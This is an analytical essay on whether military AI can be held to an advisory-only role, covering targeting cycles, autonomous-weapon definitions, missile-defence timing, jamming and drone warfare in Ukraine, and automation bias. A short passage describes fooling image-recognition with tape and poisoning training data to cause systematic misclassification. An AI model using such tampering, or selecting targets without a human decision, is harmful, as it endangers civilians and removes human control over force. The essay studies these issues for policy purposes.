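# Whether military AI can be kept advisory under competitive pressure

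## What an advisory-only limit permits and forbids

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for many jobs, from scheduling repairs to reading satellite images, and some of these directly affect whom and what they attack. For those jobs, an advisory-only limit lets AI inform or recommend a use of force, but only an authorised person may initiate it, through a separate, deliberate act. Rivalry makes this limit difficult to keep, because states that keep a person in every decision to strike may each fear that the other will stop doing so and gain speed or numbers as a result. Exactly what the limit permits and forbids is less obvious than it looks, and until that is clear, it is hard to judge whether the limit could last indefinitely under such pressure.

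American practice is already close to this limit. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that every US regional military command uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital mission-control platform. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on internal documents seen by Bloomberg. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would offset the risks if the revision reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment over force.

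### One strike, step by step

Military doctrines treat a strike as one pass through a targeting cycle. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several published versions of the cycle into four phases in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Suppose rockets are falling on a port and a commander wants the launchers destroyed.

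In the first phase the commander sets the objective, such as ending the rocket fire within a week while sparing the town around the launch sites. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for setting such objectives is still more aspiration than practice, though wargames that use AI may shape the objectives indirectly.

Most of the AI is used in the second phase, when the staff must find the launchers, list them and choose a weapon for each. Image-recognition models search drone and satellite pictures for vehicles, language models read intercepted messages, and another program combines the results. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), drawing largely on Palantir's own claims, describes how the company's MetaConstellation does this with satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data, and alerts the staff when events match a rule they have written. Generals have reason to want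 such tools. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told the military news site Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

Software can then nominate targets. A program may list a person as a target because their daily movements resemble those of people already under suspicion. Other tools suggest a munition or estimate harm to nearby civilians. Staff might also feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system and ask it which to strike first, and people would vet the answer, according to a US defence official in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

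The third phase is execution. If a launcher drives off, software tracks it, reports its new position and proposes whichever aircraft or drone is in range. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly does a similar job for people, using phone locations to alert its operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. Someone then authorises the attack, and a weapon goes to the target. An autonomous weapon operates only in this phase, and it takes over identifying, selecting and striking the target.

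In the last phase, software compares images from before and after the strike and helps the staff judge whether the launcher is out of action. If the launcher still works, it goes back on the target list. The phases constantly overlap and affect one another, so a program's damage assessment in the morning can be the basis for another strike that afternoon.

"The decision to use force" therefore develops over time and involves several people. Blanchard and Bruun trace its origins to the first three phases. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people involved in a single strike by a small piloted drone on the Ukrainian front. They include a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload,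 and a commander who makes the engagement call. An advisory-only limit protects the commander's job, but software could replace the pilot and the sensor operator without breaching it.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data to help people decide. It can describe (flag a vehicle in an image), predict (forecast where a column will move) or recommend (nominate a target), and one system may do any or all of these. Wood and colleagues date the first such systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the decision rules by hand. Developers now train the systems on data.

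An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons, which execute targeting decisions based on general instructions people gave in advance, from decision support systems, which facilitate decisions that people then make about particular targets. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will therefore attack the civilian unless something intervenes, while the same mistake by decision support software causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

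States have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. The most detailed official definition is in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is still autonomous if operators can halt an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, though the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and prioritize potential targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator chooses the target.

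Neither American nor British policy sets an advisory-only limit. The US Department of Defense requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it permits autonomous weapons, most of them after a review by senior officials. British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Under either wording, a government could decide that, for some weapons in some settings, a person's decision to switch the weapon on is enough.

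A second problem is that the same machine can fall under both definitions. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that which definition applies at the moment of attack depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on anything built into the equipment.

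Bondar and Mande, writing for CSIS, argue that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile, although target selection is moving into the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones. They want the term "autonomous weapon" to cover any agent, in a munition or in a command program, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems right, and an advisory-only limit needs it, because otherwise a state could keep every drone dependent on outside orders and let a program issue them. But they also claim that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is a much wider category and would include a good deal of ordinary decision support. Bondar and Mande want clearer definitions so that the United States can adopt autonomy faster. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an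 Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing terms, while granting that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The ladder of delegation

The limit is easier to place on a scale than between two categories. At each step below, the machine does something that a person did at the step before.

| Rung | What the software does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Finds, sorts and fuses information | Works out what it means and what to attack | Vehicles flagged on satellite images |
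| Recommendation | Nominates or ranks targets, proposes a weapon | Chooses among the proposals or rejects them | A generative model ranking a target list |
| Action after approval | Prepares the attack and carries it out on command | Approves each engagement | Patriot in manual mode |
| Action unless vetoed | Selects and attacks | Watches, and can stop it | Patriot in auto-fire mode under a crew's eye |
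| Action alone | Selects and attacks | Activates it beforehand | A munition that searches an area for any tank of one model |

Military writers call a person "in the loop" when each engagement needs that person's approval, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless the person stops it. The advisory-only limit permits the first arrangement and forbids the second. Its name is slightly misleading, because on the third rung the machine also aims, flies and strikes once a person has told it to. The limit forbids any attack that would go ahead if everyone in the command post did nothing.

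It is unclear whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. In one analysis, CSIS finds that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy on board and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but some pages later it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### The limit stated exactly

An advisory-only limit forbids any software output from triggering the use of force unless a person who knows what the proposed target is takes a separate action directed at that target or discrete group of targets. That person must have the authority, time and information to refuse.

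"Separate" excludes turning the system on and staying silent, either of which a government might want to count as approval. Someone turns on every autonomous weapon, so if that were enough, the limit would forbid nothing. Silence doesn't count because a person who fails to press a stop button has not acted.

Authority means that a refusal ends the matter. A junior officer whose "no" only sends the proposal on to colleagues until somebody agrees does not have that authority. Time is the condition under most strain at present. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

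The requirement of information is harder to define. Decision support software is meant to organise and filter what its users see. An officer who sees only the program's conclusion can refuse it only on a hunch, so the rule has to include access to the underlying evidence, such as the original image or a second source. Even then, the officer may approve the recommendation because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that operators who passively approve recommendations turn decision support into a de facto autonomous weapon.

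Lawyers and engineers can write separateness and authority into orders and software as yes-or-no requirements, but time and information are matters of degree. A rule that left out time and information would be far easier to check, but a state could comply with it by having an officer press "approve" every few seconds.

### Four cases at the edge

When one officer approves a target list in bulk, the resulting strikes appear to count as semi-autonomous under the American definitions, because an operator has selected every target. An advisory-only limit requires more, and whether bulk approval meets it depends on how much time the officer has for each target. Michael Kurilla, the former head of US Central Command, has described a system that could prosecute "over a thousand targets every 24 hours", and ABC 17 News reported that it was in use against Iran in 2026. One officer approving a thousand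 targets round the clock would have 86 seconds for each. Ten officers sharing the same thousand targets would have about 14 minutes for each, which might be enough for a fixed radar site but is probably too little for an apartment block.

The age of the information also matters, because a building that was a command post on Monday may shelter families by Thursday. A bulk list stays within the limit if the approving officer can examine and strike out any single entry, and if someone checks before release that the facts still hold. Approving "every launcher the system finds this week" violates the limit. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction when it defines a specific target group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

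The second case is a drone that keeps following a chosen vehicle after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile targeting". It relies on terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The Department of Defense counts it as semi-autonomous. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* in effect does too, because it draws the line at independent selection and pursuit of a target and treats as permissible munitions that loiter before striking a target designated by a person. The advisory-only limit can also accept this, because a person chose the vehicle and the drone is only completing the attack, much as a shell does after it is fired.

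A shell lands within a minute or so, but a drone may follow its target for much longer, into a crowded street where the pilot would have called off the attack. So the permission needs limits on time and place. American policy requires the weapon to finish the attack within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further input from the operator. With the link down, the drone can't request input, so it would have to break off. It must also not switch targets, because if it loses the vehicle and searches for another that looks similar, it is selecting a target itself.

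That condition is hard to see from outside, since the same camera and software can satisfy it or violate it. American rules, for example, class homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker activates. The classification depends on how people use the missile, even though the missile itself can hit whatever is there.

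The third case is the rapid-fire gun on many warships, which in automatic mode tracks an incoming missile by radar and shoots without waiting for the crew. This clearly breaches the limit, because no human acts between the detection and the shot. A crew member who can switch the gun off is only supervising it ("on the loop"), and whoever enabled automatic mode an hour earlier was not deciding whether to fire at this missile. But a person asked to approve each shot would often have only seconds to judge, and the targets are usually machines. The Department of Defense exempts supervised defences of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided that they fire at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) to stop time-critical or saturation attacks. Any limit that navies would accept probably needs a similar exception, written narrowly enough that nobody can stretch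 "defence" to cover a strike on the base the missile came from.

A naval mine waits, senses a hull and explodes, with no person involved after it is laid. Blanchard and Bruun note that autonomous weapons do not need AI and that some classifications include landmines. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) observes more broadly that the usual definition covers mundane equipment that has existed for decades. The American directive excludes mines by name. An advisory-only limit is a rule about AI, so it would not cover a mine that explodes on contact and contains no AI. A mine that used a trained model to tell warships from ferries by their sound would be covered and would violate the limit. That result is awkward, since the second mine is likely to kill fewer bystanders than the first. Excluding all mines would avoid this problem but create a loophole, because a state could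 apply the name to a weapon that lies in wait and then pursues what it detects.

### How much force the rule covers

Whether the limit forbids these cases depends on which uses of force it governs. A limit on all force would cover the ship's gun and the clever mine, so it would need exceptions from the start. A narrower limit on force against people would not cover most missile defence. What it would cover is close to the main worry in the diplomatic debate, which Blanchard and Bruun describe as AI that could work in open, changing surroundings and target individuals. But people and equipment are hard to separate. A crewed aircraft has people inside, and a rule that let software attack any tank would permit the killing of tank crews. To mean much, the narrower limit has to treat an attack on a crewed vehicle or an occupied building as force against people.

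The narrowest version of the limit covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It involves few systems and few decision-makers, and it does not restrict any of the four cases above if the weapons are conventional.

### Tool AI and the word "indefinitely"

The idea that AI should remain a tool came from a wider argument about advanced AI, in which weapons played a small part. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argued for "tool AI" in the *Engineering the future* section of the essay *Keep The Future Human*. Aguirre wants to halt work on systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability, and to build the many useful kinds that lack at least one of those features. Under this proposal, meaningful human control requires people to stay centrally involved and not delegate key decisions to the AI. It also requires any system that acts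 by itself to come with guarantees that bound its actions, ideally including a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

The advisory-only limit applies the first part to the use of force and is stricter than tool AI on the second. A ship's gun that acts alone might still pass as a tool by Aguirre's standard if it is narrow, bounded and fails rarely enough. Aguirre discusses the military only briefly, warning that any AI in weapons and command systems must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither.

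Aguirre proposes that we refrain from replacing humanity with machines "at least for a while". Experts made the same qualification in interviews for two scenarios of the AI future, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published in 2025. One scenario describes a world that relies on tool AI, meaning systems built to assist people. Nearly every expert interviewed preferred that future, at least for the near term. This surprised a reader whose own poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had asked about a ban on AI agents, which it implied would be permanent. Only one of 39 respondents had backed the ban. A co-author replied that the experts saw tool AI as "a great solution, but mostly interim", and that they might have reacted very differently to the phrase "locked in forever". On this reading, tool AI appealed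 to them because society could absorb the tools first and build more autonomous systems later, with better preparation.

This is an informal remark about civilian AI, and it is weak evidence of what experts think about weapons. But it shows how much the word "indefinitely" adds. A temporary pause ends on a set date or when some condition is met, and each side can prepare for that day in the meantime. An indefinite limit has no end date and does not lapse when machines reach some level of performance. It therefore needs a reason that would still hold if the machine chose targets better than the officer did. The mistakes today's software makes are not such a reason, because that objection weakens as the software improves. Legal responsibility is one candidate, since Blanchard and Bruun report that it rests with humans and cannot pass to a machine, however accurate. American policy has moved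 away from permanence. NSPM-11 calls for a yearly review of the autonomy directive so that the rules keep pace with what AI can do.

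## The military advantage of removing the human decision

A limit with no end date has to hold even when waiting for a person would deprive a force of something it badly wants. The crew may have only seconds to act, more targets may arrive than the staff can look at, or the enemy may have cut the radio link to the weapon. These situations need different remedies, though they all look like problems of speed. Better sensors give the crew more time, and more staff can handle more approvals, but neither helps when a drone has lost contact with its operator.

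### Short decision time

If a warship's radar stands 20 metres above the water and a missile approaches 5 metres above the waves, the curve of the Earth prevents the radar from detecting the missile until it is about 28 km away. This distance is approximately 4.12 × (√20 + √5) kilometres, where the numbers under the root signs are the two heights in metres and the factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere. From there, the missile reaches the ship in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, or in 28 seconds at 1,000 metres per second.

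The crew can use only part of that time. Suppose the ship needs 10 seconds to confirm the contact and work out its track, and the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km away with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. They then have to fire within about 70 seconds of first seeing the slower missile, or about 18 seconds for the faster one. After tracking, a person has roughly a minute to decide about the slower missile and 8 seconds for the faster one. If the interceptor misses the faster missile, there is no time to decide on a second shot.

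Eight seconds may be just enough time for a human decision. In a 2026 paper, ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) concludes from cognitive research that people need roughly 3 seconds to build a minimal picture of what is happening, and that extra time stops helping much after about 7. Some of that research was on drivers of automated cars, so the figures may be too low for an officer who has to tell a missile from an airliner on a radar screen. Although ARI campaigns for human control, it does not insist on it here. It wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems.

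A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres up would detect the same missile sooner, at about 235 km, which leaves 13 minutes at the lower speed and nearly 4 at the higher. But such aircraft are expensive, and no navy can keep one above every ship.

Attackers rarely face such time pressure, since a force that wants to destroy a bridge can choose when to strike. They have less time against moving targets. Remote pilots in Ukraine can face signal delays of two to three seconds, according to CSIS's March 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, and a truck at 80 km/h travels between 44 and 67 metres in that time. But the delay mainly makes steering harder, and a pilot who has chosen the truck as a target can leave the steering to software.

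### Large numbers of targets

Suppose 60 attack drones arrive in five minutes, and an officer needs 30 seconds to look at each one and approve or refuse a shot. That is 1,800 seconds of work to finish in 300 seconds, so the base needs six officers. Keeping six on duty round the clock takes 18 people on eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for leave and sickness. If the same 60 drones arrive in one minute, the base needs 30 officers on duty at once. The base can solve this problem by recruiting more officers, though doing so is expensive.

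The number of officers needed depends heavily on how long a proper decision takes. At ARI's 5 seconds per drone, one officer could deal with all 60 drones in the five minutes, while at two minutes per drone the job would need 24 officers. Approving attacks by group would reduce that number. If the radar shows the drones as a single formation over open sea, an officer can deliberately approve an attack on that formation as one discrete group.

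Recent raids on Ukraine have been at least this large, but a raid can last for hours. *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave* (Vivdych, 2026) describes one from early December. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russia sent 96 attack drones and seven missile drones on 28 August. At 30 seconds each, one person could review all 103 in 52 minutes.

Missile supply, rather than human approval, may be the bottleneck in Ukraine's defence against Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukraine was stopping 55% of them in late September (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*) and 80% by early December, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). At that rate, about ten of the 52 jets in the December wave would still get through. Slow approvals could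 be one reason, but Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, points out that the missiles that work against these drones are all imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Removing the officer from the decision would not increase the supply of those missiles.

Approvals take up little of an attacker's labour. Zelensky wants Ukraine to launch 1,000 long-range drones a day, up from more than 300. One person could give each a final 30-second check in 8 hours and 20 minutes, although a building in a city should get a much longer check. Piloting small drones takes far more people, but the limit allows software to do it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day.

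### Lost communications

ARI considers the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. If jamming cuts the link to nine out of ten drones, an officer can approve an attack only by the tenth. Adding more officers would not help, because the other nine drones cannot receive orders from anyone.

Choosing the target before the link fails helps against jamming, as does protecting the link. According to CSIS, Russian units use portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and large, power-hungry systems that disrupt much wider areas. An advisory-only limit is almost no disadvantage against the portable jammers. Ukrainian guidance software locks on from about 1 km away on average. At 25 metres per second, the drone flies for about 40 seconds after a person has chosen the target, and it is inside the jammed zone for only the last 12 seconds.

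Wide-area jamming requires other methods, several of which keep the operator. A fibre-optic drone is controlled through a cable it trails, so it has no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these drones now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. VGI-9, a common Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area and the pilot can take over again.

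For a fixed target, a person can approve the strike before launch, and the weapon then only has to navigate to it. Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) attribute the improvement to better satellite navigation.

That leaves targets that move, lie beyond the reach of a cable and are inside a widely jammed area, such as a missile launcher that relocates every hour. Operators can't approve a specific target at launch because they don't know where the launcher is, and jamming prevents them from approving the strike once the drone has found it. Relay drones reduce this problem, but CSIS notes that they are not always available or reliable. In these cases, removing the human decision lets a force strike targets that it could not strike by adding staff.

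Autonomy has an advantage even where a radio link to an operator would work. Many detectors find drones by their radio signals, and a drone that needs no operator can fly without transmitting. *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reports that Russia's AI-enabled Molniya drones may escape early warning for this reason.

### Evidence from Ukraine

Most of the automation on Ukraine's small drones handles the end of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on, and terminal guidance completes the attack. The Bumblebee, from a venture backed by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, can finish an attack after jamming has cut off its pilot, according to a New York Times report summarised in Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*.

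CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that a target now often takes one or two drones instead of eight or nine. The second claim adds little to the first, because at a 12% success rate, a hit takes about eight drones on average.

These figures are estimates rather than measurements, and CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers, some of whom sell the guidance. The gain also depends on the pilot. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small-drone missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Compared with a skilled pilot, the software raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, less than CSIS's headline factor of three to four. A hit means landing within a "reasonable radius", so it may disable a tank without destroying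 it.

Manufacturers' claims about hitting moving targets have exceeded reported performance. Makers told CSIS that VGI-9 could strike vehicles travelling at up to 80 km/h, while Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry and its innovation agency Brave1 tested guidance modules from seven companies on moving ground targets, and six passed and were recommended for purchase, according to Шподарева (2026), in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*. Passing a buyer's trial is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, but it does not establish the hit rate in combat.

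In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS that Ukraine wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. An advisory-only limit permits all of these drones as long as a person chooses each target, so the largest reported battlefield gain from AI does not require removing the human decision.

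Whether drones select their own targets is a separate question. CSIS wrote in March 2025 that full autonomy was not yet present in the war in Ukraine. The best-documented case since then is a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the drone carried an experimental system for autonomous targeting.

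That judgment rests on physical evidence. The Molniya drones that attacked the city had cameras but no antennas to link them to an operator. They flew in a group of about six and sent no radio signals, and investigators found Nvidia minicomputers costing a few hundred dollars on board, according to Kun.uz's *Toʻliq sunʼiy intellekt boshqaruvidagi Rossiya droni Ukrainada 3 nafar tinch aholini oʻldirgan* (2026). The wreckage also held unencrypted object-recognition software that was still readable, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) says buyers can get it through resale markets.

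The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody steered the drone or approved its final move. It is weaker evidence that the drone selected its own target, because a drone without a link can also fly to a place that a person chose in advance. The recognition software makes it likely that the drone did select its target. The drone hit a wall and exploded before reaching that target, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), so it is unclear whether the system worked. All these accounts depend on Ukrainian officials and specialists, who had the wreckage but are a party to the war.

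The evidence on Russia's long-range weapons is strongest for the less autonomous functions. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* finds that Russia already uses drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, lock on automatically and keep homing after the link is lost. For weapons that search for and choose their own targets, it relies on reports from Ukrainian intelligence. Kryzhanivska (2026), in the *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December and that the systems run on computers that cost about $100. Kryzhanivska cites the analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes that Russia is using these daytime raids to calibrate its guidance. This is an inference from how the raids look, but it would explain why Russia flies by day when its drones do better at night.

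Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA, pe fondul intensificării dezbaterii* reports that Ukrainian soldiers insist people on their side still decide whether to attack.

### Uncrewed forces and autonomous ones

In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and small drones and no infantry. CSIS calls it the first fully unmanned operation, but soldiers controlled every machine remotely. An uncrewed weapon is therefore not necessarily autonomous, though Ukrainian officials often use the two words interchangeably and American officials have begun to do something similar.

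On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Each service will also set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The team building it, Project Agincourt, is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

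*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the command's timetable, based on a 30 November memo that Vincent obtained. Guidance to the forces, including instructions on career fields for robotics, was due by 4 December. Talks with Congress about the command's powers are due by 31 December, and the nomination of a commander is due by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but if Congress does not pass any, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

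Despite the command's name, the mission statement in the memo refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An advisory-only limit would not affect most of that work, because a force can buy cheap drones in huge numbers and still have a person choose what they attack. The greater risk to the limit is institutional. ARI warns that programmes gain supporters with a stake in them once procurement starts, and that doctrine adapts to the weapons available. Officers at the headquarters who have built careers on autonomous warfare will probably resist a rule against its most advanced form.

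The same caution applies to Russian spending. Zelensky has cited internal Russian documents that, according to Zoria, show plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area before they strike). These weapons are uncrewed, but the total doesn't show how many would choose their own targets. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* reports heavy Chinese investment in military AI, from logistics and decision support to autonomous platforms. This is evidence of interest, but it falls well short of showing that Chinese forces have given up human approval for any class of weapon.

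### What the human decision is worth in combat

Human review can also make attacks more effective, because software that recognises objects fairly well can still attack the wrong ones much of the time. Suppose drones search a district with 10 military trucks and 190 civilian ones. Their software flags 90% of the military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones. That is 9 military trucks and 9 or 10 civilian ones, so about half of the attacks would hit civilian trucks, wasting a drone each time. A person who caught most of these errors could nearly double the number of military trucks destroyed per drone.

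Recognising the object may not be enough to decide whether to strike it either. CSIS describes one Ukrainian guidance product whose target types range from tanks and artillery to civilian cars and minivans. After the software identifies a minivan, someone still has to find out who is in it.

Error rates also depend on where a system is used. ARI recounts that Maven's image recognition, trained at first on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan, was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine until its developers added local satellite images. Training sets can be small, too. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would amount to less than ten hours of video. They concede that well-chosen stills are more useful for training than continuous film, but the set is still small for a weapon that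 can pick targets without an operator.

An enemy will also try to cause errors. Researchers have stuck a few pieces of tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. An enemy could also tamper with training data so that a model consistently mistakes one class of vehicle for another. ARI argues that people can recognise such tricks when algorithms do not, and that an opponent who can predict an autonomous weapon's behaviour can exploit it. CSIS, by contrast, thinks AI software can see through decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, provided engineers keep retraining it. Both claims may be right, because people and software probably fail on different tricks. That is a reason to use people and software together where there is time.

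The best-known warning comes from Iraq in 2003, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and later an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. ARI's account draws on a study by John Hawley, who worked on the system's human factors. The operator had less than ten seconds to deal with the Tornado. The Army then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would need one more human step. In the second incident, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" as a precaution, which automatically triggered an engagement. The director either did not know that it would or had forgotten.

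Both losses occurred with people at the controls, so they are not a simple argument for having a person present. The second loss does support a strict version of the limit, because readying the launchers was not a decision to attack that aircraft. A system that required separate approval for the target would not have fired just because the launchers were ready. The Tornado loss is harder to use as evidence, because the crew might have approved the same mistake within those ten seconds.

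The delay from human review hardly matters in planning. Project Ploughshares describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project that uses AI to help staff plan operations at what its backers call machine speed. If software cut a twelve-hour planning job to 20 minutes and officers spent another 20 minutes checking the result, the staff would finish 18 times as fast as before.

### Missions ranked by what the limit would cost

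The table starts with the mission that would lose most if a person had to approve each use of force. The order is a judgment based on what a military loses by waiting and whether it can avoid that loss by spending more.

| Mission | Cost of keeping the human decision | Ways to reduce the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Last-second missile defence | Possibly the ship or base, since a person may have under ten seconds | Airborne radar, or a narrow exception |
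| Hunting mobile targets under wide-area jamming | Many of the targets, for as long as the link is down | Relay drones, better links |
| Defence against drone raids | More staff, such as six officers for 60 drones in five minutes | Larger crews, approval of discrete groups |
| Small-drone attacks on chosen vehicles | Little, if software may complete the attack | Early lock-on, fibre-optic cable |
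| Strikes on fixed targets | Minutes | Approval before launch |
| Planning and intelligence | Almost nothing, because the limit allows advice | None needed |
| Cyber defence of a force's own networks | Nothing, if the limit covers only uses of force | None needed |

Cyber defence would gain the most from removing human approval if the limit covered it. Software may have to block an address or disconnect an infected computer within a second, thousands of times a day, so waiting for approval would defeat the purpose. But the limit does not cover these actions, because a military that disconnects its own computers is not using force against anyone. The limit would apply if the software struck back and caused physical damage, for instance by shutting down a power station. Human review would add little delay in that case, because finding out who is behind an intrusion usually takes much longer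 than approving a response.

An exception for last-second missile defence would weaken the limit only slightly, because these weapons stay close to what they protect. Hunting mobile targets under jamming is a harder case, because the drones search wide areas where civilians live. Almost any long-range drone could also qualify for an exception, since the enemy might start jamming at any moment. This may also be the use where a state would gain most by cheating.

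## How human approval becomes a formality

A state can lose human control over strikes without breaking or changing any rule. Officers still approve every strike, as the limit requires, but in practice software determines what they approve. This is harder to notice than a drone without an antenna, because every strike has an approval on file. Oliverio reports that witnesses at the September 2026 hearing in Washington told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

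### How an adviser comes to decide

An officer can choose only among the targets shown on the screen. If a program ranks 200 possible launch sites and shows only the top ten, the officer may study those ten carefully, but nobody has reviewed the other 190.

Software can also lead a person to order an attack they would not otherwise have considered. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven Smart System, detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack on it, which killed two men and blew off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive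 press, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

A heavier workload then leaves less time to review each proposal. A command that receives ten times as many proposals could add officers to keep up, but commands also use such software to save staff. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the larger cell, several people would have handled the same target file and could have noticed a mistake in it.

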